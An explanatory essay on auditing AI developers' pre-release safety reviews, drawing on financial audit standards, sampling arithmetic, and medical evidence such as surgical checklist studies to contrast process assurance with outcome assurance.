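# Process Assurance and Outcome Assurance in Audits of AI Safety Controls

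## What is process assurance, and how does it differ from outcome assurance?

Process assurance is an independent conclusion that an organisation's stated procedures exist and that its people followed them. Outcome assurance is an independent conclusion about the result those procedures are meant to secure, such as accurate accounts, a patient's recovery or the safety of an AI model. Both are valuable because they are independent. Managers make a claim, and someone who does not answer to them gathers evidence on it and gives an opinion to shareholders, regulators or the public.

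A good process can have a bad outcome, and a poor process can have a good one. A surgeon can follow the protocol exactly and still lose the patient, while a careless surgeon can have a year of good results. The same applies to companies that build the most capable AI models. Before a release, their staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping someone build a biological weapon, and someone decides whether the safeguards are good enough. An outsider with access to the records can check whether those steps took place, but it is much harder to check whether the released models are safe. Anyone who reads an audit under the Illinois audit law or the White House Accord will want to know whether the auditor examined the process or the outcome.

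### The vocabulary, and an invented developer

Most of the terms come from financial audit and carry over to AI safety with little change. In the United States, the main text on testing controls is *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. The standard covers audits of a company's controls over financial reporting.

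A hypothetical developer forbids releasing any model or major update until a reviewer signs a safety review. The reviewer reads a file of test results, compares them with the company's written limits on dangerous capabilities, and signs or refuses. At the end of the year, an auditor samples 25 of that year's releases and examines the review for each one.

The signed review is a *control*, a procedure or mechanism that exists to prevent or detect a specified failure. Its *control objective* is the result the developer wants from it, which here is to release no model with an unmitigated dangerous capability. The PCAOB describes a control objective as "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls", so nobody can call a control effective without stating what it should achieve. A *test of controls* is an audit procedure that gathers evidence on whether a control is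 well designed and works as designed.

A *deviation* is a sampled case in which the control did not operate as prescribed. Perhaps one of the 25 releases has no review at all, or the reviewer signed two days after launch. A deviation is not the same thing as an unsafe model: the update that skipped its review may be harmless, and one that passed may not be. Nor does a single deviation settle the verdict on the control. PCAOB's reasoning is that controls never give absolute assurance of meeting their objectives, so an individual control can count as effective without a perfect record. (What 25 clean results allow an auditor to infer about the rest of the year is a question of sampling.)

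*Criteria* are the benchmarks against which an auditor judges the subject of the engagement. Financial auditors use accounting principles to judge accounts and a control framework to judge controls. The PCAOB says the auditor should use the same "suitable, recognized control framework" that management used for its own evaluation.

*Reasonable assurance* is the high but not absolute level of confidence that a financial audit gives. In an audit of controls, the auditor obtains reasonable assurance that the controls have no serious weakness, and effective controls in turn provide reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. A clean opinion on controls therefore gives high confidence in controls that themselves give high, but not absolute, confidence in the accounts. Some standards for internal audit (audit by a function inside the company that reports to its board) also permit a lower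 level, *limited assurance*. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends limited assurance where a developer cannot safely give auditors the technical evidence they need, provided the auditors explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

### Four ways to test one safety review

Suppose one of the 25 releases is an update to a coding model. An auditor can test the review of that update in four ways. PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines them, and *AS 2201* ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most.

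In an inquiry, the auditor asks the reviewer how she works through a file, what would make her refuse, and whether anyone pressured her to sign. Her answers may indicate where the review could go wrong, but the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as support for concluding that a control is effective.

Observation means watching the control in operation, for example by sitting in on a review meeting. PCAOB notes that the evidence covers only the moment of watching, and that people may work differently when they know someone is watching. The review of the coding update is already over, so the auditor can only watch a different review.

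When inspecting records, the auditor checks whether the reviewer signed before the release, whether she had the authority to sign, and whether the file contains the test results that the policy requires. The PCAOB's example of inspection as a control test is searching records for evidence of authorisation. For AI developers, Gomez and colleagues propose a stricter check, a cryptographic comparison between the model version that went through safety evaluation and the version that went into production. This would detect a swap that an auditor could not find by checking signatures.

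In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a control that company staff performed. She uses the same file and written limits to reach her own decision, then compares it with the reviewer's. If the reviewer signed even though one result was over the limit, the form will look fine on inspection, but reperformance should expose the mistake.

Even reperformance is limited. If the evaluation team's tests failed to reveal something the model can do, the auditor sees the same reassuring file the reviewer saw, and both sign. To find the error, the auditor would have to run better tests on the model itself. That would no longer be a test of the control but a *substantive procedure*, which looks for errors in the result without relying on the control that produced it. The activity might look much the same, but its purpose has changed, and PCAOB classifies audit procedures by their purpose.

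### Three questions under one label

"Process versus outcome" is a handy contrast, but it runs together three questions that an auditor has to answer with different evidence:

1. Did people follow the procedure?
2. Would the procedure meet its objective if competent people followed it?
3. Did the organisation meet the objective?

For the hypothetical developer, the three questions are whether a reviewer signed before each of the 25 releases, whether this kind of review, done competently, would stop a dangerous model, and whether the released models were free of unmitigated dangerous capabilities.

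The PCAOB splits the effectiveness of a control into two parts. A control has *design effectiveness* if, when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed, it meets its objective and can effectively prevent or detect the errors or fraud that matter. It has *operating effectiveness* if it is working as designed and the person who performs it has that authority and competence. A completed form is therefore not enough to show operating effectiveness. If a reviewer cannot interpret the test results or had no power to refuse, the control is deficient in operation even if she signed every page.

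A full control test therefore checks more than whether somebody signed the forms. Suppose the auditor finds that the developer's review considers only how a model answers questions and never what it can do with internet access. In the PCAOB's terms, this is a deficiency in design, because the review would miss its objective even if it ran exactly as written. The auditor would have to conclude that the control is deficient even if all 25 forms were in perfect order. "Box-ticking" is a fair description of an audit that stops at the forms, but not of one that takes the design test seriously.

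The full test does not establish whether the organisation met the objective. Under PCAOB's rules, a material weakness is a deficiency that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting past the controls, so one can exist in a company whose accounts contain no material misstatement. The severity of a deficiency depends on what could get past the controls, whether or not anything has. Accounts can also contain misstatements when controls are effective, and the auditor's report on controls must warn that internal control "may not prevent or detect misstatements".

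Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax as a case of formally sound oversight on top of technical controls that failed. Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. Patching is itself a control, and it did not operate, so this was a failure of process as well as outcome. An auditor who had tested the patching as well as the governance documents would have had a decent chance of finding the problem by ordinary means. The breach is therefore a good argument for testing the right controls, but weak evidence on the harder case in which the right control runs as designed and the result is still bad.

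### The same distinction in medicine

Health care researchers debated this distinction long before AI developers did. In *Evaluating the quality of medical care*, Donabedian (1966) described three things an assessor can examine. *Structure* is the setting, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications and administration. *Process* is the care itself, including whether doctors applied what is currently known to be good practice. *Outcome* is what happened to the patient, in terms of recovery, restored function or survival. An assessor who examines structure assumes that good arrangements lead to good care, a link Donabedian thought was often not well established. He called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of the quality of care, but listed many reasons why they are awkward to use.

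The three questions do not correspond exactly to his three categories. A hospital's written protocol is closer to structure, a doctor's adherence to it is process, and whether the protocol is any good depends on the link between process and outcome. His warnings about evidence apply more directly. Most studies of care relied on clinical records, and he asked whether such studies were rating "the record or the care provided". In one of his examples, the researcher Lembcke checked diagnoses at a hospital whose pathologist had reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb's lining, in 60 to 65 per cent of the tissue samples from one common procedure. The true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent, but an inspector who only confirmed that every patient had a pathology report would not have found the error.

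Donabedian also saw that a doctor might deserve a good mark despite such errors. If the assessor is judging the doctor's reasoning, it may not matter that the laboratory supplied false data. Similarly, if the reviewer at the hypothetical developer reasons well from a misleading file, an operating test would rightly pass her, but anyone who wanted to know about the model would need to examine the file.

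### How an audit shrinks to the signature

A design test needs criteria, but audits of AI safety reviews lack an agreed benchmark for an adequate review. Such a benchmark would have to specify which capabilities to test for, how hard evaluators must try to draw them out, what result is too dangerous for release, and how much a safeguard must reduce the risk. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still described the field's standards and evaluation methods as "nascent".

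Their list of sample control tests illustrates the difficulty. Comparing the evaluated version of a model with the released version gives a yes-or-no answer. Another test requires the auditor to confirm that evaluators used rigorous elicitation techniques, meaning serious attempts to bring out what a model can do, and that the results accurately reflect its capabilities. Whether the techniques were rigorous depends on whose standard is used. To confirm the second part, the auditor must assess whether the findings are true, which goes beyond checking the procedure.

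An auditor in this position can legitimately rely on her own expert judgment, but another competent auditor may judge differently, and a reader has little basis for choosing between them. Donabedian described the same problem in medicine, where the validity of standards of good practice depends on how far the profession agrees on them, and judgments of quality become ambiguous when equally legitimate authorities disagree. It is safer for the auditor to use the developer's own policy as the benchmark. She then checks whether the review matches the policy instead of whether it is adequate, and since the policy requires a signature, much of her work is checking that the reviewer signed. The design test can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it, because there is no firm standard for judging the design. A developer with an undemanding policy also gets a clean result more easily than one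 with a strict policy.

Secrecy can also limit an audit. Gomez and colleagues point out that auditors who get no interviews, walkthroughs or incident records can assess only how a control looks on paper, not whether it works in practice. If these auditors also lack a benchmark, they can do little more than read the policy.

The lack of a benchmark limits what an auditor can call adequate more than what she can call inadequate. She doesn't need an agreed standard to see that a review after launch cannot prevent a release, or that a reviewer without authority to refuse is a weak safeguard. The PCAOB makes a related point, that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is.

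A more general pressure may also push in the same direction. The London School of Economics credits its accounting professor Michael Power with first identifying the rapid spread of auditing as a way to govern organisations, in *The Audit Explosion* and *The Audit Society*. Power argued that auditors need something they can check, so organisations rearrange themselves to supply it, and attention drifts from the work itself to the systems and records around it. He was describing a tendency across many kinds of institution, which doesn't show that any particular audit has gone that way. But the invented developer has a clear incentive to follow it. The easiest way to prepare for the auditor's visit is to improve the form by adding a compulsory signature box and an automatic timestamp. That would make the next 25 releases easier to audit without changing any of the tests that the evaluators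 run on the models.

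## What does a clean control test prove, and what does it leave open?

Suppose the auditor finds no deviations in all 25 reviews she sampled. Each was signed before the launch by someone with the authority to refuse it. But the developer released other models and updates during the year, and she did not check those. How many of their reviews could be missing without her sample showing any gaps?

### What 25 clean reviews show about the rest of the year

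Let p be the share of the year's releases that have a deviation. A release that the auditor picks at random has no deviation with probability 1 − p, so all 25 are clean with probability (1 − p)^25. If the developer skipped 2 per cent of its reviews, the auditor would still get a clean sample about 60 per cent of the time, and if it skipped 5 per cent, about 28 per cent of the time. At 20 per cent, the chance falls below one in 200.

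An auditor can turn this around and ask how high p would have to be before a clean sample became implausible. If "implausible" means a chance of 5 per cent, she sets (1 − p)^25 equal to 0.05 and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113

The 95 per cent upper bound on the deviation rate is therefore about 11.3 per cent. This means that if the auditor tested many developers who each skipped at least that share of their reviews, at most one in 20 would show her a clean sample. It does not mean that this developer has a 95 per cent chance of being below 11.3 per cent. Nor is the bound an estimate of how many reviews the developer skipped. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on audit sampling, the auditor's best estimate is the rate in the sample, which here is zero, but she must also consider the risk that the true rate is higher than she can accept.

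The *tolerable rate* is the highest rate she can accept. The PCAOB suggests that 5 per cent or less might be reasonable for an auditor who wants to rely heavily on a control and will not test it any other way, and 10 per cent or more for one who has other evidence. The auditor of the hypothetical developer would need 59 clean reviews to bring the bound down to 5 per cent. The PCAOB's example uses 60, and McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from the American accounting profession's audit guide, gives a bound of 4.9 per cent for 60 clean items. She would need 299 clean reviews for a bound of 1 per cent, which may be more releases than the developer makes in a year.

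A sample of about 25 is still realistic. The US housing department (HUD, 2011) gives auditors a sample size of 23 if they want 90 per cent confidence, can tolerate a 10 per cent exception rate and expect no exceptions. If they can tolerate only a 5 per cent rate, the sample size is 48.

The formula only works under certain assumptions, and the easiest one to get wrong is that the auditor has a complete list of releases. If she draws her 25 from the register of completed reviews, every item will have a review, and even reading the whole register would not reveal a release that skipped review. The PCAOB likewise says that an auditor cannot find items omitted from an account by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, she might start from shipping documents. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a log of what actually went into production. Even that may not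 be enough if the policy covers only "major" updates, because staff can remove a change from the population by labeling it minor.

The sample must also be random, and ideally drawn from the whole year. If the developer chooses the 25 files, the calculation is invalid. A missing file normally counts as a deviation, so the auditor cannot just replace it with another.

The formula also assumes a large population. If the developer made only 40 releases, a clean random sample of 25 would rule out three or more deviations at the same confidence, but not two, so the upper bound on the deviation rate would be two in 40, or 5 per cent. With so few releases, the auditor might as well read the other 15 files and remove the sampling risk. She would still face *nonsampling risk*, which includes the risk of choosing an unsuitable procedure or failing to recognise an error in a document she reads.

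A deviation rate also gives every release the same weight. If 24 of the 25 sampled releases are small fixes and the developer's most capable new model is not in the sample, 11.3 per cent is a poor guide to how the most important releases were reviewed. When auditors test account balances, the PCAOB has them examine individually any item for which they cannot justify accepting sampling risk. An auditor of safety reviews has the same reason to read the file of every flagship release.

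### From a signature to a safe model

Even 299 clean reviews would show only that reviewers sign before release. The PCAOB says such samples help the auditor conclude "whether the controls are being applied as prescribed". An auditor can conclude from this that a model is safe only if several other things are also true, and a clean test supports some of them much better than others.

| What has to be true | How it could be false | What a clean control test contributes |
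|---|---|---|
| The record is genuine | Someone filled in or backdated the form after the launch | Good support, if the auditor compares the form with system logs |
| The review took place | The reviewer signed without reading the file | Some support, since a signature is indirect evidence of reading |
| The reviewer was competent and free to refuse | She could not interpret the results, or a refusal would have damaged her career | Support only if the auditor tests competence and authority as well as signatures |
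| The criteria were right | The written limits leave out a dangerous capability | Support only from a test of design, which needs a benchmark |
| The test evidence was valid | The evaluators failed to draw out something the model can do | None, unless the auditor also tests how the evaluators produced it |
| The conclusion was correct | The reviewer misjudged what the results meant | Some support, if the auditor reperforms the review |
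| The conclusion still holds in use | The developer later gave the model new tools, or users found a way around a safeguard | None, because the test concerns the decision at release |

An auditor who only inspects forms has decent evidence for the first row of the table and weaker evidence for the second. A full test of design and operating effectiveness covers more rows, but largely not those on valid evidence and later use. Reperformance does not help her detect bad evidence, such as the false pathology reports in Donabedian's example, because she works from the same file.

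Rough arithmetic shows why better records help only to a limited extent. Suppose each of the seven conditions holds for 95 per cent of releases and failures are independent. All seven then hold for about 70 per cent of releases. If the developer made its records perfectly genuine and ensured that every review took place, the figure would rise only to 77 per cent, because the other five conditions could still fail.

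Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A manager who presses a reviewer to sign quickly may also be pressing the evaluators to finish early. A broken link does not in itself make a model dangerous. The PCAOB makes a similar allowance in accounting: a payment with no evidence of approval may still be proper, so errors in the accounts ordinarily occur at a lower rate than deviations from controls. Safety depends on how many dangerous models get through, and that number depends on how many candidates are dangerous and how many of those the review would catch.

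### Skipped reviews and weak reviews

*Review sensitivity* is the share of unsafe candidates that a safety review would catch. Suppose 5 per cent of candidates are unsafe, and the review catches 70 per cent of those and never refuses a safe one. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are unsafe. The review stops 35 of them and approves the other 15 with every required signature, so 1.5 per cent of all candidates are both unsafe and approved.

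Now suppose staff skip 11.3 per cent of the reviews, the most that a clean sample of 25 leaves room for, and release those candidates anyway. If u is the share of candidates that are unsafe, s the sensitivity and k the share of reviews that staff skip, the share of candidates that are unsafe and released is

u × (1 − s × (1 − k))

Suppose 5 per cent of candidates are unsafe, 88.7 per cent of the required reviews take place, and reviews catch 70 per cent of the unsafe candidates they examine. The share of all candidates that are unsafe and not caught is then 0.05 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.887), or about 1.9 per cent. If every review takes place but reviews catch only 30 per cent of the unsafe candidates, that share is 3.5 per cent.

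| Assumed state of the control | Unsafe releases per 1,000 candidates | Chance that a sample of 25 is clean |
|---|---|---|
| Every review takes place and catches 70% | 15 | 100% |
| Staff skip 11.3% of reviews; the rest catch 70% | 19 | about 5% |
| Every review takes place and catches 30% | 35 | 100% |
| Staff skip every review | 50 | 0% |

An auditor who checks signatures would very probably notice the problem in the second row, which adds four unsafe releases, but would have no chance of noticing the one in the third row, which adds 20. Staff would have to skip 57 per cent of reviews to add as many unsafe releases as the fall in sensitivity from 70 to 30 per cent does, and the chance of a clean sample would then be less than one in a billion.

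These figures are invented, and different ones can make the signature look more important. If the review catches 95 per cent of unsafe candidates, 2.5 per 1,000 get through when staff do every review, but nearly 8 get through when they skip 11.3 per cent. Checking that reviews take place is most useful when the reviews are good, because skipping a poor review changes little.

The calculation also assumes that staff skip reviews at random, which may be false. A team in a hurry to match a competitor's launch has a strong reason to skip the review of its most capable model, which is also the most likely to be dangerous. In the worst case, the skipped reviews include those of every unsafe candidate. All 50 are then released even though staff skip only 5 per cent of reviews, and a clean sample of 25 cannot rule out a rate that low.

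The auditor cannot learn the review's sensitivity from a sample of releases, because every candidate in it has passed. She could also ask for the refusals. On the assumptions above, a review with 70 per cent sensitivity should refuse 3.5 per cent of candidates, so 100 candidates in a row would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. A year with no refusals would therefore be suspicious, but she could not tell from the count whether the review had missed dangerous models or the developer had submitted hardly any. To measure sensitivity, she needs cases in which she already knows the right answer, such as candidates with planted flaws.

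### High compliance in the operating theatre

Medicine offers a comparison because researchers can count the results of one of its controls, the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist. The operating team confirms the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, antibiotics and a count of the sponges.

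Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and complications from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, and neither fall appears to be due to chance.

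They also measured the process by recording whether teams took six safety steps. Data collectors watched 37.5 per cent of the operations themselves, and clinical teams recorded the rest. Teams took all six steps for 34.2 per cent of patients before the checklist and 56.7 per cent after it. Outcomes improved a great deal even though full adherence was still only a little over half.

The process score was a poor guide to which hospitals would improve. At one hospital, teams took all six steps for about 94 per cent of patients in both periods, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. At another, teams did not complete all six steps for any patient in either period, and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. Improvement in single steps explains part of the fall at the second hospital, where correct use of antibiotics rose from 29.8 to 96.2 per cent. At the first, the benefit may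 have come from the team introductions and briefings that the checklist also required, for which the researchers could not measure adherence. Some of the benefit may also be luck.

The study had no control group, and the teams knew researchers were studying them. Haynes and colleagues accepted that people may work better when they think someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect), although the result held whether or not a data collector was in the room.

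The Canadian province of Ontario then introduced something closer to an ordinary compliance regime. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. A designated coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, decided whether the team had completed it. Hospitals reported using it in 92 per cent of operations from April to June 2010 and in at least 98 per cent after that.

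*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared patients' outcomes at 101 hospitals in a three-month period before each adopted a checklist and a three-month period after. It covered 109,341 procedures before and 106,370 after, more than any of the other 12 studies in a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither fall was statistically significant. No hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more.

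Deaths may have fallen even though the study found no significant fall. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data fit anything from a 20 per cent cut in the odds of dying to a 3 per cent rise. They do rule out a benefit on the scale of the eight-hospital study, where the death rate roughly halved.

### Did Ontario's surgeons use the checklist?

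The obvious reply is that reported use is not real use. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial to accompany the Ontario study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reprinted remarks from it under that headline. There is good evidence that hospitals elsewhere overstate their use of checklists, or at least define it generously:

- In one Dutch hospital, which Urbach and colleagues themselves cite, teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory.
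- Hospitals in Colorado reported that checklists were standard practice. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, sent trained observers to ten of them, who watched 854 cases and found the shortfall in the title.
- Wangoo (2016), in *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, reviewed 13 studies of compliance. Teams started the checklist in more than 90 per cent of cases, but how often observers saw them finish it varied widely. They completed the last part, before the patient leaves the room, less than half the time.

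If the same was true in Ontario, the study tested an order to report that a checklist had been used, not the checklist itself, and the failure was in the top two rows of the table above. A reply in The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t* argues that a government mandate will do little without a serious effort to change how surgical teams work. It contrasts Ontario with Scotland, where death rates had been flat for three years and then fell by an average of 0.06 per cent a year after full implementation. If those are percentage points, the contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Ontario's fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent is the same size, over about nine months. Ontario's fall was not statistically significant, and Urbach and colleagues note that surgical outcomes tend to improve over time anyway.

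Other critics blamed the design of the study. According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, Atul Gawande, a surgeon who had worked on the original checklist study, suggested that the later study included too few operations, that the cases were not complex enough, and that three months was too soon to look for an effect. His objection about the number of operations is hard to accept because the sample was about 28 times the size of his own, though a rarer outcome does need a larger sample. His objection about timing is more persuasive.

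In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied that few of their critics had considered the simpler possibility that the checklist does less than people thought. Many of its items had been standard practice in North America for years. Halving deaths would exceed the combined effect of the checklist's parts, and earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. On this view, Ontario's teams may well have used the checklist, and the weakness was in the design of the control or the evidence for it.

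Both explanations are plausible, and both may be partly right. Ontario's compliance figures cannot distinguish between them, because a hospital would report 98 per cent whether its teams used a weak checklist faithfully or rushed through a good one. But the hospitals reported those figures themselves. An independent auditor who sat in on operations would have a much better chance of telling the two apart, so the Ontario case is stronger evidence against trusting records than against control tests in general.

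The argument over the checklist also gives reason to doubt that people skip controls at random. Urbach and colleagues cite strong evidence that surgical teams use the checklist most often on low-risk patients and tend to omit it in emergencies, when the risk of death is high. In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell sharply only among patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist. The researchers in Ontario attributed much of that pattern to which patients got a full checklist. For an AI developer, this suggests that a low rate of missing reviews is less reassuring than it looks until someone has checked which releases were not reviewed.

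### Why a failed test can be more informative

Statistically, one missing review out of 25 makes little difference. McGraw Hill's table puts the upper bound on the deviation rate at 11.3 per cent with no deviations, 17.7 per cent with one and 23.2 per cent with two. But a deviation is a specific event that the auditor can investigate, and a clean file contains nothing comparable.

The PCAOB requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their number, including whether they were deliberate or came from carelessness or a misunderstanding. Suppose one of 25 release reviews was signed two days after launch. If the reviewer was ill and her deputy did not know the rule, the other 24 reviews are probably unaffected. If a manager told the reviewer to backdate the form, the auditor has to doubt the other 24 as well, because forms at this company can look correct and still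 be false.

More generally, a clean result is often weak evidence because it is easy to get. Suppose half of all developers have sound reviews and the other half have reviews that catch very little. Suppose also that 95 per cent of the first group would pass a signature check, as would 80 per cent of the second, since signing a form is easy. The chance that a given developer has sound reviews then rises from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent if it passes, and falls to 20 per cent if it fails.

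A harder test makes a pass much stronger evidence. If the auditor also examines the design of the review, watches reviewers at work and repeats some of their decisions, perhaps only 20 per cent of the hollow developers would pass. If 95 per cent of the sound ones still passed, a pass would raise the chance that the developer is sound from 50 to 83 per cent. A failure would lower it to about 6 per cent, which is still a larger change, but the difference between the two changes would be smaller than with the easier test.

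## How do financial auditors get from tested controls to a sound conclusion?

A control test gives direct evidence about a review but only indirect evidence about the models that pass it. Similarly, testing a company's controls gives financial auditors only indirect evidence about its accounts, so in the United States they audit the accounts as well.

### One audit, two opinions

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, usually called SOX 404, requires managers of listed companies to report whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the firm that audits the accounts must also examine these controls, and the PCAOB calls the combination an integrated audit. The auditor gives one opinion on whether the accounts fairly present the company's financial position and another on whether the company maintained effective internal control, often in a single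 report.

The two audits share much of their evidence but have different objectives. The opinion on controls depends on whether there is a *material weakness*, a gap that could let a material misstatement through. An auditor who finds a single material weakness must give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts are correct.

Suppose a company's finance team books $40 million of January's sales in December, and the company's controls miss the mistake. The auditor finds it by comparing the sales ledger with shipping documents, and the company corrects the figure before publishing its accounts. The auditor gives a clean opinion on the accounts but probably not on the controls, because the PCAOB treats it as an indicator of a material weakness when an auditor finds a material misstatement that the controls would have missed.

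Finding no mistakes in the accounts does not show that the controls worked. The UK edition of the international standard ISA 330, FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised June 2016)* (2016), states that the absence of detected misstatements "does not provide audit evidence" that the related controls are effective. The accounts may be right because the finance staff were careful that year, or because nothing happened that would have tested the controls. The PCAOB also requires auditors to test a control directly, although it lets a lack of misstatements influence how much testing they do. By the same reasoning, the fact that an AI developer's models have never caused serious harm does not show that its safety review works.

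The two opinions also cover different periods. The opinion on the accounts covers whole years, but the opinion on controls applies only to the last day of the financial year. If a company replaces a faulty control in September and the new one runs long enough to be tested, the auditor can give a clean opinion on controls in December without testing the old one. This matters little in a financial audit, because the auditor has to check the whole year's figures anyway. But an AI developer with a clean opinion on its controls as of 31 December might have released models under a faulty review for most of the year. Without a second audit, nobody would have checked those models.

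For companies listed in the US, the PCAOB does not let an auditor give an opinion on controls without also auditing the accounts, and it requires both reports to carry the same date.

### The audit risk model

The better the controls are, the less checking of the accounts an auditor needs to do. Auditors express this with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

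The definitions are in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standards* (2010), which set out the PCAOB's standards on risk:

- *Audit risk* is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that are materially misstated.
- *Inherent risk* is how susceptible an item in the accounts is to material misstatement before anyone considers the controls.
- *Control risk* is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent such a misstatement or detect it in time.
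- *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss it.

The auditor chooses the audit risk she can accept, assesses the inherent and control risks, and solves for detection risk, the chance that her own procedures miss a material misstatement. Suppose she accepts an audit risk of 5 per cent and sets inherent risk at its maximum of 1. If she does not rely on the controls, control risk is also 1, and detection risk can be no more than 5 per cent. If she tests the controls and concludes that control risk is only 0.3, the tolerable detection risk rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or about 17 per cent.

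The last column of this table shows roughly how much work each level of detection risk requires. The figures come from the sampling formula for clean reviews, assuming the auditor wants to find at least one error if 5 per cent of the items in an account are wrong.

| Control risk | Tolerable detection risk | Items to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 45 |
| 0.3 | about 17% | 35 |
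| 0.1 | 50% | 14 |

The earlier calculation for safety reviews multiplied 0.05 by 0.3 to get 15 unsafe releases per 1,000 candidates. It used the same model without the last term, detection risk. An auditor who tests only the review has a detection risk of 1, because she never looks for unsafe models. If she also tested the approved models and found half of the unsafe ones, 7.5 per 1,000 candidates would remain undetected.

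The auditor can misjudge control risk. If she assesses it at 0.3 and plans her work accordingly, but the controls miss 70 per cent of misstatements, the true audit risk is 0.7 × 0.167, or nearly 12 per cent, which is more than double her target. If she had relied on the controls and done no substantive work, the risk would have been 70 per cent, so the substantive work also protects her against misjudging the controls.

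Multiplying the risks is valid only if they are independent. The PCAOB says its slightly more detailed version of the model is not meant as a formula that includes every factor. A manager who falsifies sales records well enough to get past the company's controls may well have prepared false documents for the auditor too. In AI safety, an auditor who uses the developer's test methods is likely to miss the same capabilities the developer missed. Her tests might then find far fewer than half of the unsafe models that got past the developer's controls.

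### The rule that overrides the formula

With inherent risk at 1 and control risk at 0.05, the formula allows a detection risk of 100 per cent, so the auditor would not need to check the accounts at all. But PCAOB's *AS 2301* requires substantive procedures for every significant account and disclosure, "regardless of the assessed level of control risk". These procedures must cover each relevant *assertion*, a claim implicit in the accounts, such as that recorded sales took place or that the list of debts is complete. ISA 330 has a similar rule.

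Auditors don't rely on tested controls alone, mainly because even good controls have limits that testing cannot remove. People make errors of judgment, staff collude, and managers override controls. The PCAOB ordinarily expects more substantive evidence where an assertion is more exposed to override or human error. A safety review before a major launch is exposed to both, since it depends on a reviewer's judgment and her managers may badly want to release the model.

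Every audit must include some substantive procedures. The auditor must reconcile the accounts with the underlying records and examine material adjustments the company made while preparing them. For each significant risk, including every fraud risk, she must also test individual items using tests designed for that risk. An equivalent rule for AI would require the auditor to test the developer's most capable models herself, even if the review files looked good.

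The PCAOB also requires auditors to test controls when substantive tests alone cannot give enough evidence. This may happen when a company creates and stores its records only in electronic form, or produces an estimate with a complex model. An AI auditor would often be in this position. She could test a model thoroughly and still need the developer's version controls to know that users received the same model.

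In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, proposed revisions to ISA 330 and two related standards. Its *Exposure Draft for the Audit Evidence and Risk Response Project Overall* (2026) is open for comment until 15 December, and the board plans to issue the final standards in the last quarter of 2027.

The case for compulsory substantive procedures is stronger in AI safety than in accounting. A financial auditor may have years of evidence that an automated billing system records routine sales correctly. AI auditors have no comparable evidence about how many dangerous models a safety review misses, so they have little basis for assessing control risk as low.

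### Estimates are the closest parallel to a safety judgment

Auditors can check much of a company's accounts against outside evidence, for example by asking its bank how much cash it holds. A judgment that a model is safe to release is more like an accounting estimate, which PCAOB's *AS 2501* describes as a measurement that generally involves subjective assumptions and uncertainty. A typical example is a bank's allowance for loans that its customers will not repay. Nobody knows the right figure at the end of the year, but the auditor still has to decide whether the bank's figure is reasonable. The standard gives three approaches, which the auditor can use separately or together.

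The auditor can test the process the company used to produce the estimate. The PCAOB classes this as a substantive procedure, although it sounds like process assurance. The auditor has to evaluate the method, the data and the significant assumptions, including those that are easy to manipulate and those where a slight change would greatly alter the estimate. Confirming that the bank's credit committee met and approved the figure is not enough.

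In a safety review, the auditor would ask whether the tests suited the capability in question and whether the file contained all the results. She would also have to identify the assumptions behind the decision. The reviewer might have assumed that outside attackers would try no harder than the company's evaluators, or that staff would quickly ban anyone who misused the model. The second assumption concerns the company's own future conduct. Under the PCAOB's test for such assumptions, the auditor looks at the company's record of doing what it said it would, its written plans, its reasons and its ability to carry out the plans. For the most uncertain estimates, a financial auditor must also understand how managers analysed the effect of changing their assumptions. A safety auditor could ask whether the reviewer would still have signed if the evaluators had made ten times as many attempts to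 break the safeguards.

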